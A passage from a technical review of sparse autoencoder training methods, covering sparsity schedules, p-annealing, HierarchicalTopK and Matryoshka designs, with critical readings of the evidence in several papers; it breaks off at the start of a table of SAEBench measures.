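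The interpretability figures are less reliable because two tables conflict. Roy and colleagues call a latent specialised if its activity carries enough information about a single property of the image, such as shape or position. For dSprites at $k = 50$, one table gives 1,188 specialised latents and another gives 328. The second table gives 1,188 at $k = 500$, and 328 is also the figure for Shapes3D at $k = 50$.

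The plot of the extra training on dSprites starts from about 1,188 specialised latents at $k = 50$, which agrees with the first table. If that table is right, the paper has no valid count for dSprites at $k = 500$, and so no evidence that lowering $k$ reduced the number there. On Shapes3D, the number fell from 905 to 328 but partly recovered during the extra training, rising by 82%, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent collapse.

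The study shows that a schedule can leave a third or more of the latents almost inactive. It doesn't establish a fundamental limit, because Guo and colleagues greatly reduced the number of dead latents at a much smaller $k$ by combining a schedule with AuxK.

### Starting too high and starting too low

A latent can be alive and still have the wrong direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how a schedule affects latents' directions, using their artificial data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. They trained two BatchTopK autoencoders, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. They moved both linearly to an L0 of 11 over 25,000 steps, then held them there for another 5,000.

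The autoencoder that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it was stuck in a local minimum, a set of directions that no small change can improve. Training favours mixed directions when L0 is too low, but it has no particular tendency towards wrong directions when L0 is too high.

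An earlier example shows how lowering L0 can then select the right directions. With two active latents, the directions $f_1 - 0.2f_2$ and $f_2 - 0.2f_1$ perfectly reconstruct an input containing only $f_1$. With one active latent, their lowest squared error is about 0.04, while the true features give no error. Lowering L0 from two to one therefore introduces an error that training can reduce by correcting the directions.

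Raising L0 doesn't always create such a penalty. In the other two-feature example, where $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, one latent for $f_1$ and one for the pair reconstruct every input perfectly with a single active latent. If L0 then rises to two, the encoder can keep the $f_1$ latent off whenever the pair latent fires, and the error stays at zero. Training therefore doesn't push the latents to separate the features, even though two active latents are enough to do so.

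The asymmetry may be weaker than this experiment suggests. Both starting points, 2 and 20, are nine away from the true L0 of 11, but 20 is less than twice the true L0, while 2 is less than a fifth of it. Autoencoders trained at a constant L0 of 18 already learned many features correctly, so the one that started at 20 probably had much less to correct. Starting at 6 would be a fairer comparison, because 6 is about as far below 11 in proportion as 20 is above it. The autoencoder that started at 2 may also have still been improving slowly and needed more than 5,000 steps at the correct L0. A longer final phase would test this.

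A constant L0 of 11, the correct value, also recovered every feature, so starting with a higher L0 did no harm in this experiment but had no advantage.

Starting with a high L0 also doesn't protect the features if the final L0 is too low. In the earlier five-feature experiment, the SAE started at the correct solution and moved away from it when trained at too low an L0. *Llama Scope* uses $k = 50$ for 90% of training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 is near 200 for two smaller models. If it is similar for the model in *Llama Scope*, the latents could become mixed during that 90% of training.

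### Searching for the correct L0 on the way down

If starting high is safe, an autoencoder could in principle find its own L0 by descending until the features begin to mix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried this with $c_{\text{dec}}$, the average similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their artificial data. Every 100 training steps, their search changes L0 by a small amount $\delta$. At the next check, it estimates the slope

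$$g = \frac{c_{\text{dec}}^{\text{new}} - c_{\text{dec}}^{\text{old}}}{\delta}$$

using values of $c_{\text{dec}}$ averaged over the latest 10 steps. If lowering L0 also lowers $c_{\text{dec}}$, then $g$ is positive and the search should continue downwards. Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, uses $g$ to choose the next change in L0.

Just above the correct L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is almost flat, so the sign of $g$ depends largely on noise and the search may stall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore add a small bias meant to keep L0 falling. Their printed formula replaces $g$ with $g - 0.1|g|$, but if Adam is minimising $c_{\text{dec}}$, this pushes L0 up on average. For example, slopes of 0.01 and −0.01 would become 0.009 and −0.011. A plus sign would push L0 down, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

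The search works very well on artificial data but needs a lot of tuning on language models. The decoder takes many steps to respond to a new L0, so a change in $c_{\text{dec}}$ may result from an earlier adjustment. By the time the slope changes sign, L0 may already be too low. In most searches the algorithm could correct this by going back up, but here even a temporary drop below the correct L0 can leave features permanently mixed.

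Small changes in L0 reduce the risk of overshooting, but their effect on $c_{\text{dec}}$ is harder to distinguish from noise. They also make $\delta$ small, which magnifies the noise in $g$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore set a minimum and a maximum for the size of $\delta$. These limits, the starting L0, the bias and Adam's learning rate all strongly affect how the search behaves. Someone who uses the search to avoid training at a series of L0 values may therefore need just as many runs to tune it.

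### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would compare autoencoders trained with and without a schedule, all with the same final $k$, width, training data and total compute. Matching the number of steps isn't quite enough, because early steps can take more compute when $k$ is larger, although the schedule added only about 1% to training time in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Each version would need several random seeds, because the ranking of similar autoencoders can change with the seed, as it did in Chanin's audit.

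The comparison should include versions with and without AuxK. If the schedule helps only when AuxK is absent, it works by preventing dead latents, and researchers who already use AuxK don't need it. If it helps even when both versions have almost no dead latents, it must be leading training to better directions.

The final values of $k$ could be 50, a common choice, and 200, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider more accurate for small language models. Each scheduled run should reach its final $k$ well before the learning rate decays, so that the latents have time to adapt. Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to compare the runs, because mixed features can lower it. Repeating the comparison on artificial data, such as *SynthSAEBench*, would show whether the schedule helps the autoencoder recover more of the true features, and sparse probing could test whether any improvement carries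 over to a language model.

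## Does it help to change the sparsity penalty during training?

A schedule can change the sparsity penalty in two ways. It can raise the weight $\lambda$, which strengthens the penalty on every latent, or it can change the penalty's shape so that it pushes small latent values toward zero more strongly than large ones. Most training recipes raise the weight, but there is little published evidence on how much this helps. Changing the shape has produced better autoencoders than a constant L1 penalty, but the gain probably comes mostly from the final shape.

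### Raising the weight

In a warm-up, $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises to its final value. This protects latents whose directions are still nearly random. Suppose an input contains one feature of strength 1, and a latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of $c$ with that feature. If the latent takes the value $f$, the loss is

$$1 - 2cf + f^2 + \lambda f$$

which is lowest at $f = c - \lambda/2$. With $c = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, this is negative, so the loss is lowest with the latent off. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best value is 0.05. The latent stays on, and training can turn its direction towards the feature. Once the two directions match, the latent can withstand the full $\lambda$ of 0.4, with a value of 0.8.

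A latent that switches off too early may stay dead. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) calls this failure feature starvation. Anthropic's February 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the L1 penalty "killing off features before they find a useful direction" as a constant struggle. The remedy is to raise the penalty gradually, an idea that predates this use of sparse autoencoders. *Occam's Gates* (2015) did this with a sparsity penalty on a neural network's gates, because a strong penalty at the start could close them all.

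In Anthropic's January 2025 update, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues give a detailed recipe for training JumpReLU autoencoders. They raise $\lambda$ linearly from zero to a default final value of 20 over all of training. They also initialize the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start. The code therefore starts very dense and becomes sparser as $\lambda$ rises, much like with a schedule that lowers $k$.

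In this recipe, the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training, so $\lambda$ reaches its final value just as the weights stop changing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso broadly followed the recipe for their language-model experiments, but they dropped the learning-rate decay, and they raised $\lambda$ for only 100 million tokens so that the penalty wouldn't keep changing through most of training. Their JumpReLU runs on Gemma-2-2B lasted a billion tokens, so the autoencoders spent nine-tenths of training at the final $\lambda$.

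Other teams' warm-ups vary widely in length. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises $\lambda$ throughout training, as Anthropic does. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues used a 5,000-step warm-up, about 2% of a 500-million-token run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used the same number of steps in *Aligned Training*, but their run was a tenth as long, so the warm-up took about 20% of training. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the L1 weight over the first third of training but gave JumpReLU no warm-up. They still saw few dead JumpReLU latents, which suggests that a warm-up isn't always necessary, at least on artificial data with carefully tuned settings.

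None of these works reports an ablation that changes only the warm-up. Conerly and colleagues write that they "haven't extensively ablated" their choices. Their recipe also uses two other methods to prevent dead latents, the initial biases and a small extra loss that raises the encoder outputs of inactive latents towards their thresholds. They call the extra loss extremely helpful and think the biases are important, but say nothing similar about the warm-up. The argument for warming up $\lambda$ is sound, but nobody seems to have measured how much it helps when other such methods are used, or how long it should last.

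### Changing the shape

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced p-annealing, which replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i^{\,p}$$

where $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $p$ falls during training from 1 towards 0. At $p = 1$ this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, each active latent contributes nearly 1 whatever its size, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. For values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the sum is 10 at $p = 1$, 6.1 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.7 at $p = 0.2$.

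The derivative of the penalty gives the strength of its downward pull on each latent:

$$\lambda\, p\, f_i^{\,p-1}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the pull is 0.25 on a latent of size 4 and 1 on a latent of size 0.25. Under L1, the pull is 1 on both. A low $p$ therefore tends to remove small values while shrinking large ones less than L1 does. In the earlier example of a feature with strength 1 and $\lambda = 0.4$, L1 lowers the matching latent to 0.8. At $p = 0.5$ the latent settles at 0.89 if it starts high enough, and at $p = 0.2$ it settles at 0.96.

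The starting value matters because, for any $p$ below 1, the pull toward zero grows without limit as a latent approaches zero. If the matching latent starts at 0.005, training with $p = 0.5$ drives it to zero, where the loss is 1, even though the loss at 0.89 is only 0.39. Under L1, the same latent would grow to 0.8. The problem is worse for a latent that has only begun to learn its direction. If its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.3, L1 leaves it active at 0.1, but $p = 0.5$ drives it to zero from any starting value.

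Karvonen and colleagues saw training get stuck in such local optima in initial experiments, though they give no figures. To avoid this, they use p-continuation, a technique from compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from limited measurements). They keep $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, then lower it linearly to 0.2 by the end of training, at about 36,600 steps. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses the same idea to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. It lowers $p$ from 2.0 to 0.4 over the full run, also because larger values are easier to optimise.

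### Rescaling the weight as p falls

Changing $p$ also changes the size of the penalty. Suppose the latents on an input have values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. The penalty's sum is 1.01 at $p = 1$, 2.04 at $p = 0.5$ and 3.37 at $p = 0.2$. A constant $\lambda$ that suits the end of training would therefore be much too weak at the start. When Karvonen and colleagues tried a constant $\lambda$, annealing $p$ did worse than keeping $p$ constant.

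They now adjust $\lambda$ at each step:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s \, \frac{\sum f^{\,p_s}}{\sum f^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

Both sums run over the latent values in the most recent batches, so the total penalty stays the same when $p$ changes. In the example, $\lambda$ falls to 49% of its original value at $p = 0.5$ and to 30% at $p = 0.2$. The table shows the resulting pull on three of the latents relative to the original L1 penalty, assuming their values don't change.

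| Latent value | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Only the smallest latent is pushed toward zero more strongly than before. Rescaling keeps the total penalty constant, but the average pull toward zero, weighted by latent value, falls in proportion to $p$, so at $p = 0.2$ it is a fifth of what it was under L1. p-annealing therefore reduces shrinkage both by changing the shape of the penalty and by weakening its pull on most active latents.

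### Chess and Othello

Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one on human chess games and the other on Othello games made of random legal moves. Earlier work had shown that both models represent the state of the board internally, so researchers have many concepts to look for, such as a knight on f3, without having to guess what the models represent.

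The team trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on activation vectors of 512 entries. They scored them in two ways:

- **Coverage** finds the latent that best detects each board property, as measured by F1, and averages these scores over all the properties.
- **Board reconstruction** first finds latents that are at least 95% precise for some property on 1,000 games. It then uses them to predict the boards in 1,000 other games, and scores the predictions by F1.

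A latent that fires for a configuration of pieces, such as a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3, can help with board reconstruction even though it doesn't reliably detect either piece. The table gives the best scores for detecting pieces on squares. The linear probes are classifiers trained on labelled boards.

| | Autoencoder, language model with random weights | Autoencoder, trained language model | Linear probe, trained language model |
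|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoder scores are the best from four methods: ReLU and Gated autoencoders, each with and without p-annealing. An appendix lists lower best scores for chess (0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction), with no explanation for the difference.

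The paper reports separate results for each method only in plots. ReLU autoencoders trained with p-annealing consistently had better coverage than those trained with a constant L1 penalty, and did better on the usual measures of fidelity and sparsity. They had coverage comparable to Gated autoencoders and reduced shrinkage by a similar amount, but on chess, Gated autoencoders recovered more of the language model's loss than they did. The paper also reports "clear improvements" from p-annealing on the new metrics, which is hard to reconcile with comparable coverage if the comparison is with Gated autoencoders.

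Even if p-annealing only matches Gated autoencoders, it would still be useful because it produces an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, which takes less compute. But these results come from two small models whose concepts are unusually well defined. They include comparisons with L1 and Gated autoencoders, but not with a penalty that has a low $p$ from the start.

### Later tests

Brzozowski and Chung tested p-annealing on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using autoencoders with 4,096 latents. With p-annealing alone, about 27% of the latents (roughly 1,100) were dead. They report about 20% dead latents for standard ReLU autoencoders of this width. The two figures may not come from matched settings, so we can't conclude that p-annealing kills more latents than L1, but nothing in them suggests that it prevents dead latents. Starting at $p = 1$ gives latents time to develop, but the schedule cannot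 revive one that has died.

Their own method, aligned training, makes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions equal to 1. If an input is $a$ times a latent's decoder direction, the encoder then gives $a$ before any bias, which is the value needed to reconstruct the input. Ordinary training leaves this product free, and in many latents it is close to zero. Aligned training computes each encoder direction $w$ from a freely trained vector $v$ and the decoder direction $d$:

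$$w = v + \frac{1 - v \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\, d$$

For example, if $d = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.2, 0.3)$, then $w = (1, 0.3)$, whose dot product with $d$ is 1.

Combining aligned training with p-annealing reduced the share of dead latents to nearly zero at every sparsity level. Explained variance also rose at most levels, though p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the language model's loss in the sparsest autoencoders. Aligned training had a similar effect on dead latents without p-annealing, including in TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders. This suggests that the constraint in aligned training, rather than the penalty schedule, prevents dead latents.

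In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight kinds of autoencoder on an Othello model. They used the original checkpoints from Karvonen and colleagues for ReLU, Gated, TopK and the two p-annealed designs. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one and tried to detect it from how much the latent values changed between consecutive positions, treating an unusually small change as a sign of an illegal move. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one. Guessing gives 0.5.

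Gated scored highest, at about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the raw activation vectors. Cao and colleagues show p-annealing's score only in a chart, but it was lower than Gated's. Gated with p-annealing also scored lower than Gated alone, so p-annealing did not improve the Gated design on this task. This evidence is limited because they used one checkpoint per design and matched the autoencoders only roughly on sparsity, with L0 values from 184 to 260. The quality of board reconstruction still varied greatly between the autoencoders.

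They also found that the Othello evaluation code averages coverage over 192 properties but scores only 128 of them, leaving out blank squares, so the highest possible coverage is 0.667. If the same limit applies to the original score of 0.52, as Cao and colleagues' comparison implies, the best autoencoder reached 78% of the maximum, and the gap to the linear probe is smaller than it looks.

### Does the gain come from the schedule or the final shape?

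Testing this directly would require comparing two sets of autoencoders with the same final $p$ and L0, one trained with $p$ low throughout and the other with $p$ lowered gradually. Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor the two later studies report that comparison. The limited evidence suggests that the gain comes mainly from the penalty's final shape. According to the paper's list of contributions, the first experiments showed benefits from training with $p$ below 1, and the team proposed annealing afterwards. Lowering $p$ gradually with a constant $\lambda$ also failed, so a gradual change in $p$ isn't enough to produce a gain.

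Other methods get similar benefits without changing the penalty's shape during training. Gated autoencoders match p-annealing on coverage with a constant L1 penalty by not applying it to the output values. For a latent of size $f$ whose decoder direction has length 1, Anthropic's recipe uses the penalty $\tanh(4f)$ throughout training. The penalty is 0.38 for a latent of size 0.1 and more than 0.999 for any latent of size 1 or above, so it barely pushes large latents to shrink. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) makes a similar case for a logarithmic penalty, which separates active from inactive latents more clearly than L1 does.

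The schedule may still make a good final penalty shape easier to reach. Anthropic's warm-up could serve the same purpose, since a penalty that starts near zero can't silence many latents early on, whatever its shape. Chaudhry and colleagues change the shape gradually for each latent, starting with a uniform L1 penalty, then lowering it for latents with high average activity and raising it for the rest. Applying these different penalties immediately could permanently silence latents that were merely slow to start. On artificial data with strongly overlapping directions, about 41% of latents died with this method, compared with over 95% for TopK without an auxiliary loss. The method also adds a penalty on squared latent values, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

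In a loosely related experiment, *LaPrune* (2026) compares a schedule with a constant setting. It selects a fixed number of features with a soft rule whose sharpness either stays constant or increases during training. On a feature-selection task with budgets from 3 to 40, increasing the sharpness was competitive with keeping it constant. A schedule may therefore be most useful when the final setting is too harsh to train with from the start.

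P-annealing can add little to JumpReLU autoencoders trained with a count penalty. That penalty already has the shape that p-annealing approaches as $p$ falls to zero, and training can use it from the start because the approximate gradient acts only on latents near their thresholds. There is a stronger case for using p-annealing with an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, provided that another method prevents dead latents.

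## Can one autoencoder serve several sparsity levels?

A researcher who is unsure which $k$ to use normally trains several autoencoders and compares them. Training one and choosing $k$ afterwards would take less compute, but an ordinary TopK autoencoder works well only near the $k$ it was trained with.

### Changing k after training

Suppose a general feature $f_1$ is present on half of all inputs, and a specific feature $f_2$ accompanies it on a fifth of those. Then 40% of inputs contain $f_1$ alone and 10% contain both. The features are perpendicular and have strength 1. Compare two dictionaries of two latents each, with the same directions in the encoder and decoder:

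| Decoder directions | Expected error at k = 1 | Expected error at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0.1 | 0 |
| $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 0.3 |

As in the earlier two-feature example, the pair latent removes the error at $k = 1$. But at $k = 2$, it also fires when only $f_1$ is present, and the reconstruction becomes $1.5f_1 + 0.5f_2$. Training at $k = 1$ doesn't prevent this, because the second-largest latent never affects the output.

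Gao and colleagues saw the same problem when they changed $k$ in trained TopK autoencoders. The error kept falling for values slightly above the training $k$, then rose substantially at larger values, although the language model's predictions suffered less. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to $k$.

Lowering $k$ causes a different problem by leaving part of the dictionary unused. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) took TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained at $k = 128$ and ran them at 64 and 32. Many more latents became almost dead, firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. A latent that usually ranks between 33rd and 128th by activation seldom fires when $k = 32$.

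Gao and colleagues' remedy, Multi-TopK, adds the losses for two values of $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With $k = 32$, Multi-TopK also trains the autoencoder to reconstruct each input from its 128 largest latents, giving this second error an eighth of the weight. That was enough to make the error fall steadily as more latents were used for reconstruction, over the whole range tested, but the error at $k$ itself was slightly higher. Multi-TopK also nearly removed the difference between keeping a fixed number of latents and applying a fixed threshold.

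Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, used many more budgets, doubling $k$ repeatedly up to the full width. On CLIP, TopK autoencoders trained at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$ stopped improving soon after $k$ passed its training value, while the multi-budget autoencoder kept improving. At the smallest budgets, the multi-budget autoencoder was slightly worse than the $k = 32$ autoencoder.

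Their main reconstruction results are less relevant to sparse codes, because they were measured with every positive latent active. The sparser of the two versions with 6,144 latents had about 1,050 active per image, more than the 768 entries in the vector, so leaving 0.7% of the variance unexplained is not impressive.

### Averaging the error over every budget

HierarchicalTopK, the method that Balagansky and colleagues propose, trains on every budget from 1 to a maximum $K$. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ largest latents, the loss is

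$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2$$

Each reconstruction equals the previous one plus one more latent's contribution, so a cumulative sum produces them all in a single pass. Take an input $x = 3f_1 + 2f_2 + f_3$ with perpendicular features, three latents that match them, and $K = 3$:

| Latents used | Running reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3f_1$ | 5 |
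| 2 | $3f_1 + 2f_2$ | 1 |
| 3 | $3f_1 + 2f_2 + f_3$ | 0 |

The loss is the average, 2. An ordinary TopK loss with $k = 3$ would be 0.

The averaged loss can differ between dictionaries that have the same TopK loss. Rotating the three latents until each has the same value, about 2.16, still gives a perfect reconstruction with all three. But the error is now 9.33 with one latent and 4.67 with two, which raises the average to 4.67. The averaged loss is therefore lower when a few latents account for most of the vector. Consistent with this, HierarchicalTopK produced more latents with high values than the standard designs did.

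Training takes almost no longer than with an equally optimised TopK. In a timing test, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for TopK. The cumulative sum adds each latent's contribution only once, so for $K = 128$ it takes 128 additions, whereas building each reconstruction separately would take 8,256.

Balagansky and colleagues trained a HierarchicalTopK autoencoder with $K = 128$ and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, using a billion tokens. They compared it with separate TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained at $K = 32$, 64 and 128, and with JumpReLU autoencoders at several penalty strengths. The single autoencoder matched or beat the separate ones in explained variance at every level up to 128. It also kept many more latents in use at lower $k$.

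The loss doesn't have to include every budget. Training with 17 budgets (1 and the multiples of 8) gave results indistinguishable from training with all 128. Using only 1, 64 and 128 made reconstruction significantly worse at budgets below 128.

It is surprising that one autoencoder could beat those trained for a single $k$. At $k = 64$, for example, HierarchicalTopK and TopK compute their output in the same way, and TopK is trained mainly to minimize the error at that $k$. If training found the best possible weights, HierarchicalTopK could at most match TopK there. Any advantage must therefore come from easier or faster training, and it might shrink with more training tokens or better-tuned baselines. The paper lists a single learning rate for all its autoencoders, which may not suit every loss equally well.

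Other work has found that training one autoencoder for several sparsity levels can make it worse at some of them. Multi-TopK was slightly worse at its main $k$, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments, a loss that combined six values of $k$ gave worse results at $k = 2$ than a schedule that ended at $k = 2$. So the Gemma result is good evidence that a shared autoencoder can be competitive for $k$ between 32 and 128, but it may not hold for very small $k$.

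HierarchicalTopK also has an advantage in automated interpretability. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained at $k=128$ scored lower than those trained at $k=32$, while the single HierarchicalTopK autoencoder scored almost the same at both levels. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 therefore improved its reconstruction without making its latents noticeably harder to describe.

Balagansky and colleagues point out that they tested only one language model, on one text dataset, and relied on automated scores instead of human judgements. They also didn't test sparse probing or feature absorption. A latent that represents a common combination of concepts may be easy to describe, so a good interpretability score doesn't show that the latents separate those concepts.

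### Nesting the dictionary instead

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, nest the dictionary instead of the budget. (Zaigrajew and colleagues use the same name for their multi-budget design.) In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues number the latents and require the first $m$ to reconstruct the input alone, for several values of $m$:

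$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the active latents among the first $m$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the AuxK loss. In the main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the values of $m$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. HierarchicalTopK ranks the latents separately for each input, whereas a Matryoshka latent keeps the same position across inputs. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every input without the others, so training favours general concepts in those positions and specific ones in later positions.

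This discourages feature absorption. In the earlier example with general feature $f_1$ and specific feature $f_2$, if the encoder now has its own directions, it can turn the general latent off when $f_2$ is present and the pair latent off when $f_2$ is absent. This absorbing dictionary therefore has no error with either one or two active latents. The table compares it with a dictionary that has separate latents for the two features, averaging over the terms in each loss. The Matryoshka loss has one term for the general latent alone and one for both latents.

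| Training loss | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| HierarchicalTopK, budgets 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Matryoshka, k = 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The Matryoshka loss penalizes absorption because the general latent is inactive on the 10% of inputs that contain both features, which raises the first term's error on those inputs from 1 to 2. Putting the pair latent first would be worse still, because the 40% of inputs with $f_1$ alone would then have no active latent in the first term. HierarchicalTopK favors absorption in this example because absorption gives the lowest error when only one latent can be active. Whether HierarchicalTopK increases absorption in language models is untested.

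Bussmann and colleagues observed the Matryoshka effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an ordinary autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the general latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had specific latents for Lily and Sue and still had a general one that fired on both names.

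On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka explained 70% of the variance, and BatchTopK explained 72%. Some loss of fidelity is expected, because absorption frees active latents to describe other parts of the input. At higher L0, both designs did little damage to the language model's predictions, and about the same amount. Training Matryoshka with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

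The number of nested dictionaries also affects this trade-off. Using three instead of five improved predictions but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but significantly worsened both predictions and automated interpretability scores.

Another drawback is feature hedging, which occurs because the first latents form a narrow autoencoder. Tilting the general latent slightly towards $f_2$ lowers the total loss, as in the earlier argument about feature mixing.

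Chanin and colleagues try to balance hedging against absorption by giving the inner losses less weight. The two faults push the general latent's encoder direction in opposite ways, so they can cancel. In an artificial test with one general and three specific features, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents.

On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues set each level's weight to a fixed fraction of the next wider level's and trained with ten seeds for each fraction. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than equal weights or no nesting on sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and feature splitting (the division of one concept among several latents). Absorption also stayed low. But spurious correlation removal improved with larger fractions, and they could not explain why its results differed from those of the closely related perturbation test. They also found that a single weight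 can't always balance every feature.

Bussmann and colleagues had found that weighting the levels by the number of latents they add made absorption worse. The two findings are compatible, because that scheme gives the innermost level about 6% of the outermost level's weight, while giving each of five levels 0.75 times the weight of the next level out leaves the innermost with 32%.

Pruning an ordinary autoencoder can also produce smaller dictionaries. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the latents of TopK autoencoders with the highest average squared values and reduced $k$ in proportion. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations better at every size, but the pruned ones were more interpretable. Both kinds were trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Bussmann and colleagues used.

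### Is the choice gone or only postponed?

Matryoshka training still requires choosing an L0. Bussmann and colleagues trained five separate autoencoders to cover L0 values from 20 to 320. Using only the inner dictionaries of one autoencoder changes L0 very little. In one with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the active ones. Although Matryoshka did best on five of the eight SAEBench measures, Karvonen and colleagues still suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 for a large Matryoshka autoencoder.

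Training a separate autoencoder for each L0 also makes it harder to compare levels. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features reappear at another sparsity level or in another training run. HierarchicalTopK makes levels comparable by using the same latents at every level. A researcher can read the ten latents with the largest activations for a quick description of an input, then add the rest for a more accurate reconstruction.

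HierarchicalTopK allows $k$ to be chosen after training, up to a maximum $K$ set beforehand. That choice still matters. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 at three widths and three values of $k$, with three seeds for each combination. They measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. Width made little difference. For rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the rate fell from 64.5% at $k = 32$ to 49.7% at $k = 128$, while reconstruction improved.

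Part of that decline may come from counting the weaker activations that a larger $k$ keeps. In the autoencoder with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, 94% of the activations closest to the cutoff disappeared under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. This doesn't show that strong activations become less reliable, and Huang and colleagues didn't test HierarchicalTopK. But someone who raises $k$ for better reconstruction should probably put less trust in the latents that activate most weakly.

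Choosing $k$ after training also can't change the decoder directions, which were fitted to all the budgets together. All 128 budgets in the HierarchicalTopK experiment are below the L0 of at least 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for the same layer. If they are right that too low an L0 mixes features, keeping more latents at inference wouldn't undo the mixing.

The loss could use a different set of budgets, such as 150 to 300, but every version that Balagansky and colleagues tested included a budget of 1. To test whether small budgets harm the latents, researchers could train autoencoders with and without them, then compare sparse probing and absorption at the same $k$. If small budgets do harm the latents, researchers would have to choose both the lowest and highest budgets before training.

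## Does a better trade-off make the features more interpretable or more useful?

Most of the designs described so far aim to reconstruct activation vectors more accurately at a given L0, but researchers also want latents that they can interpret and use to detect, edit or steer what a network represents. Newer designs also improved on L1-trained ReLU autoencoders by most measures of interpretability and usefulness. Among the newer designs, however, those that reconstruct activations most accurately often don't have the most interpretable or useful latents, and simple supervised methods outperform sparse autoencoders on several practical tasks.

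### Eight measures on the same autoencoders

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They compared seven designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, p-annealed and Matryoshka) at three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000, with L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. They trained every autoencoder on the same data in the same order.

The suite also includes an unlearning test, which finds latents that fire on biology texts and forces them to negative values whenever they activate. It then measures how much the language model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology, counting only settings that leave its accuracy on unrelated subjects almost unchanged.

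The eight measures respond differently to L0:

| Measure | Effect of raising L0 |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improves |
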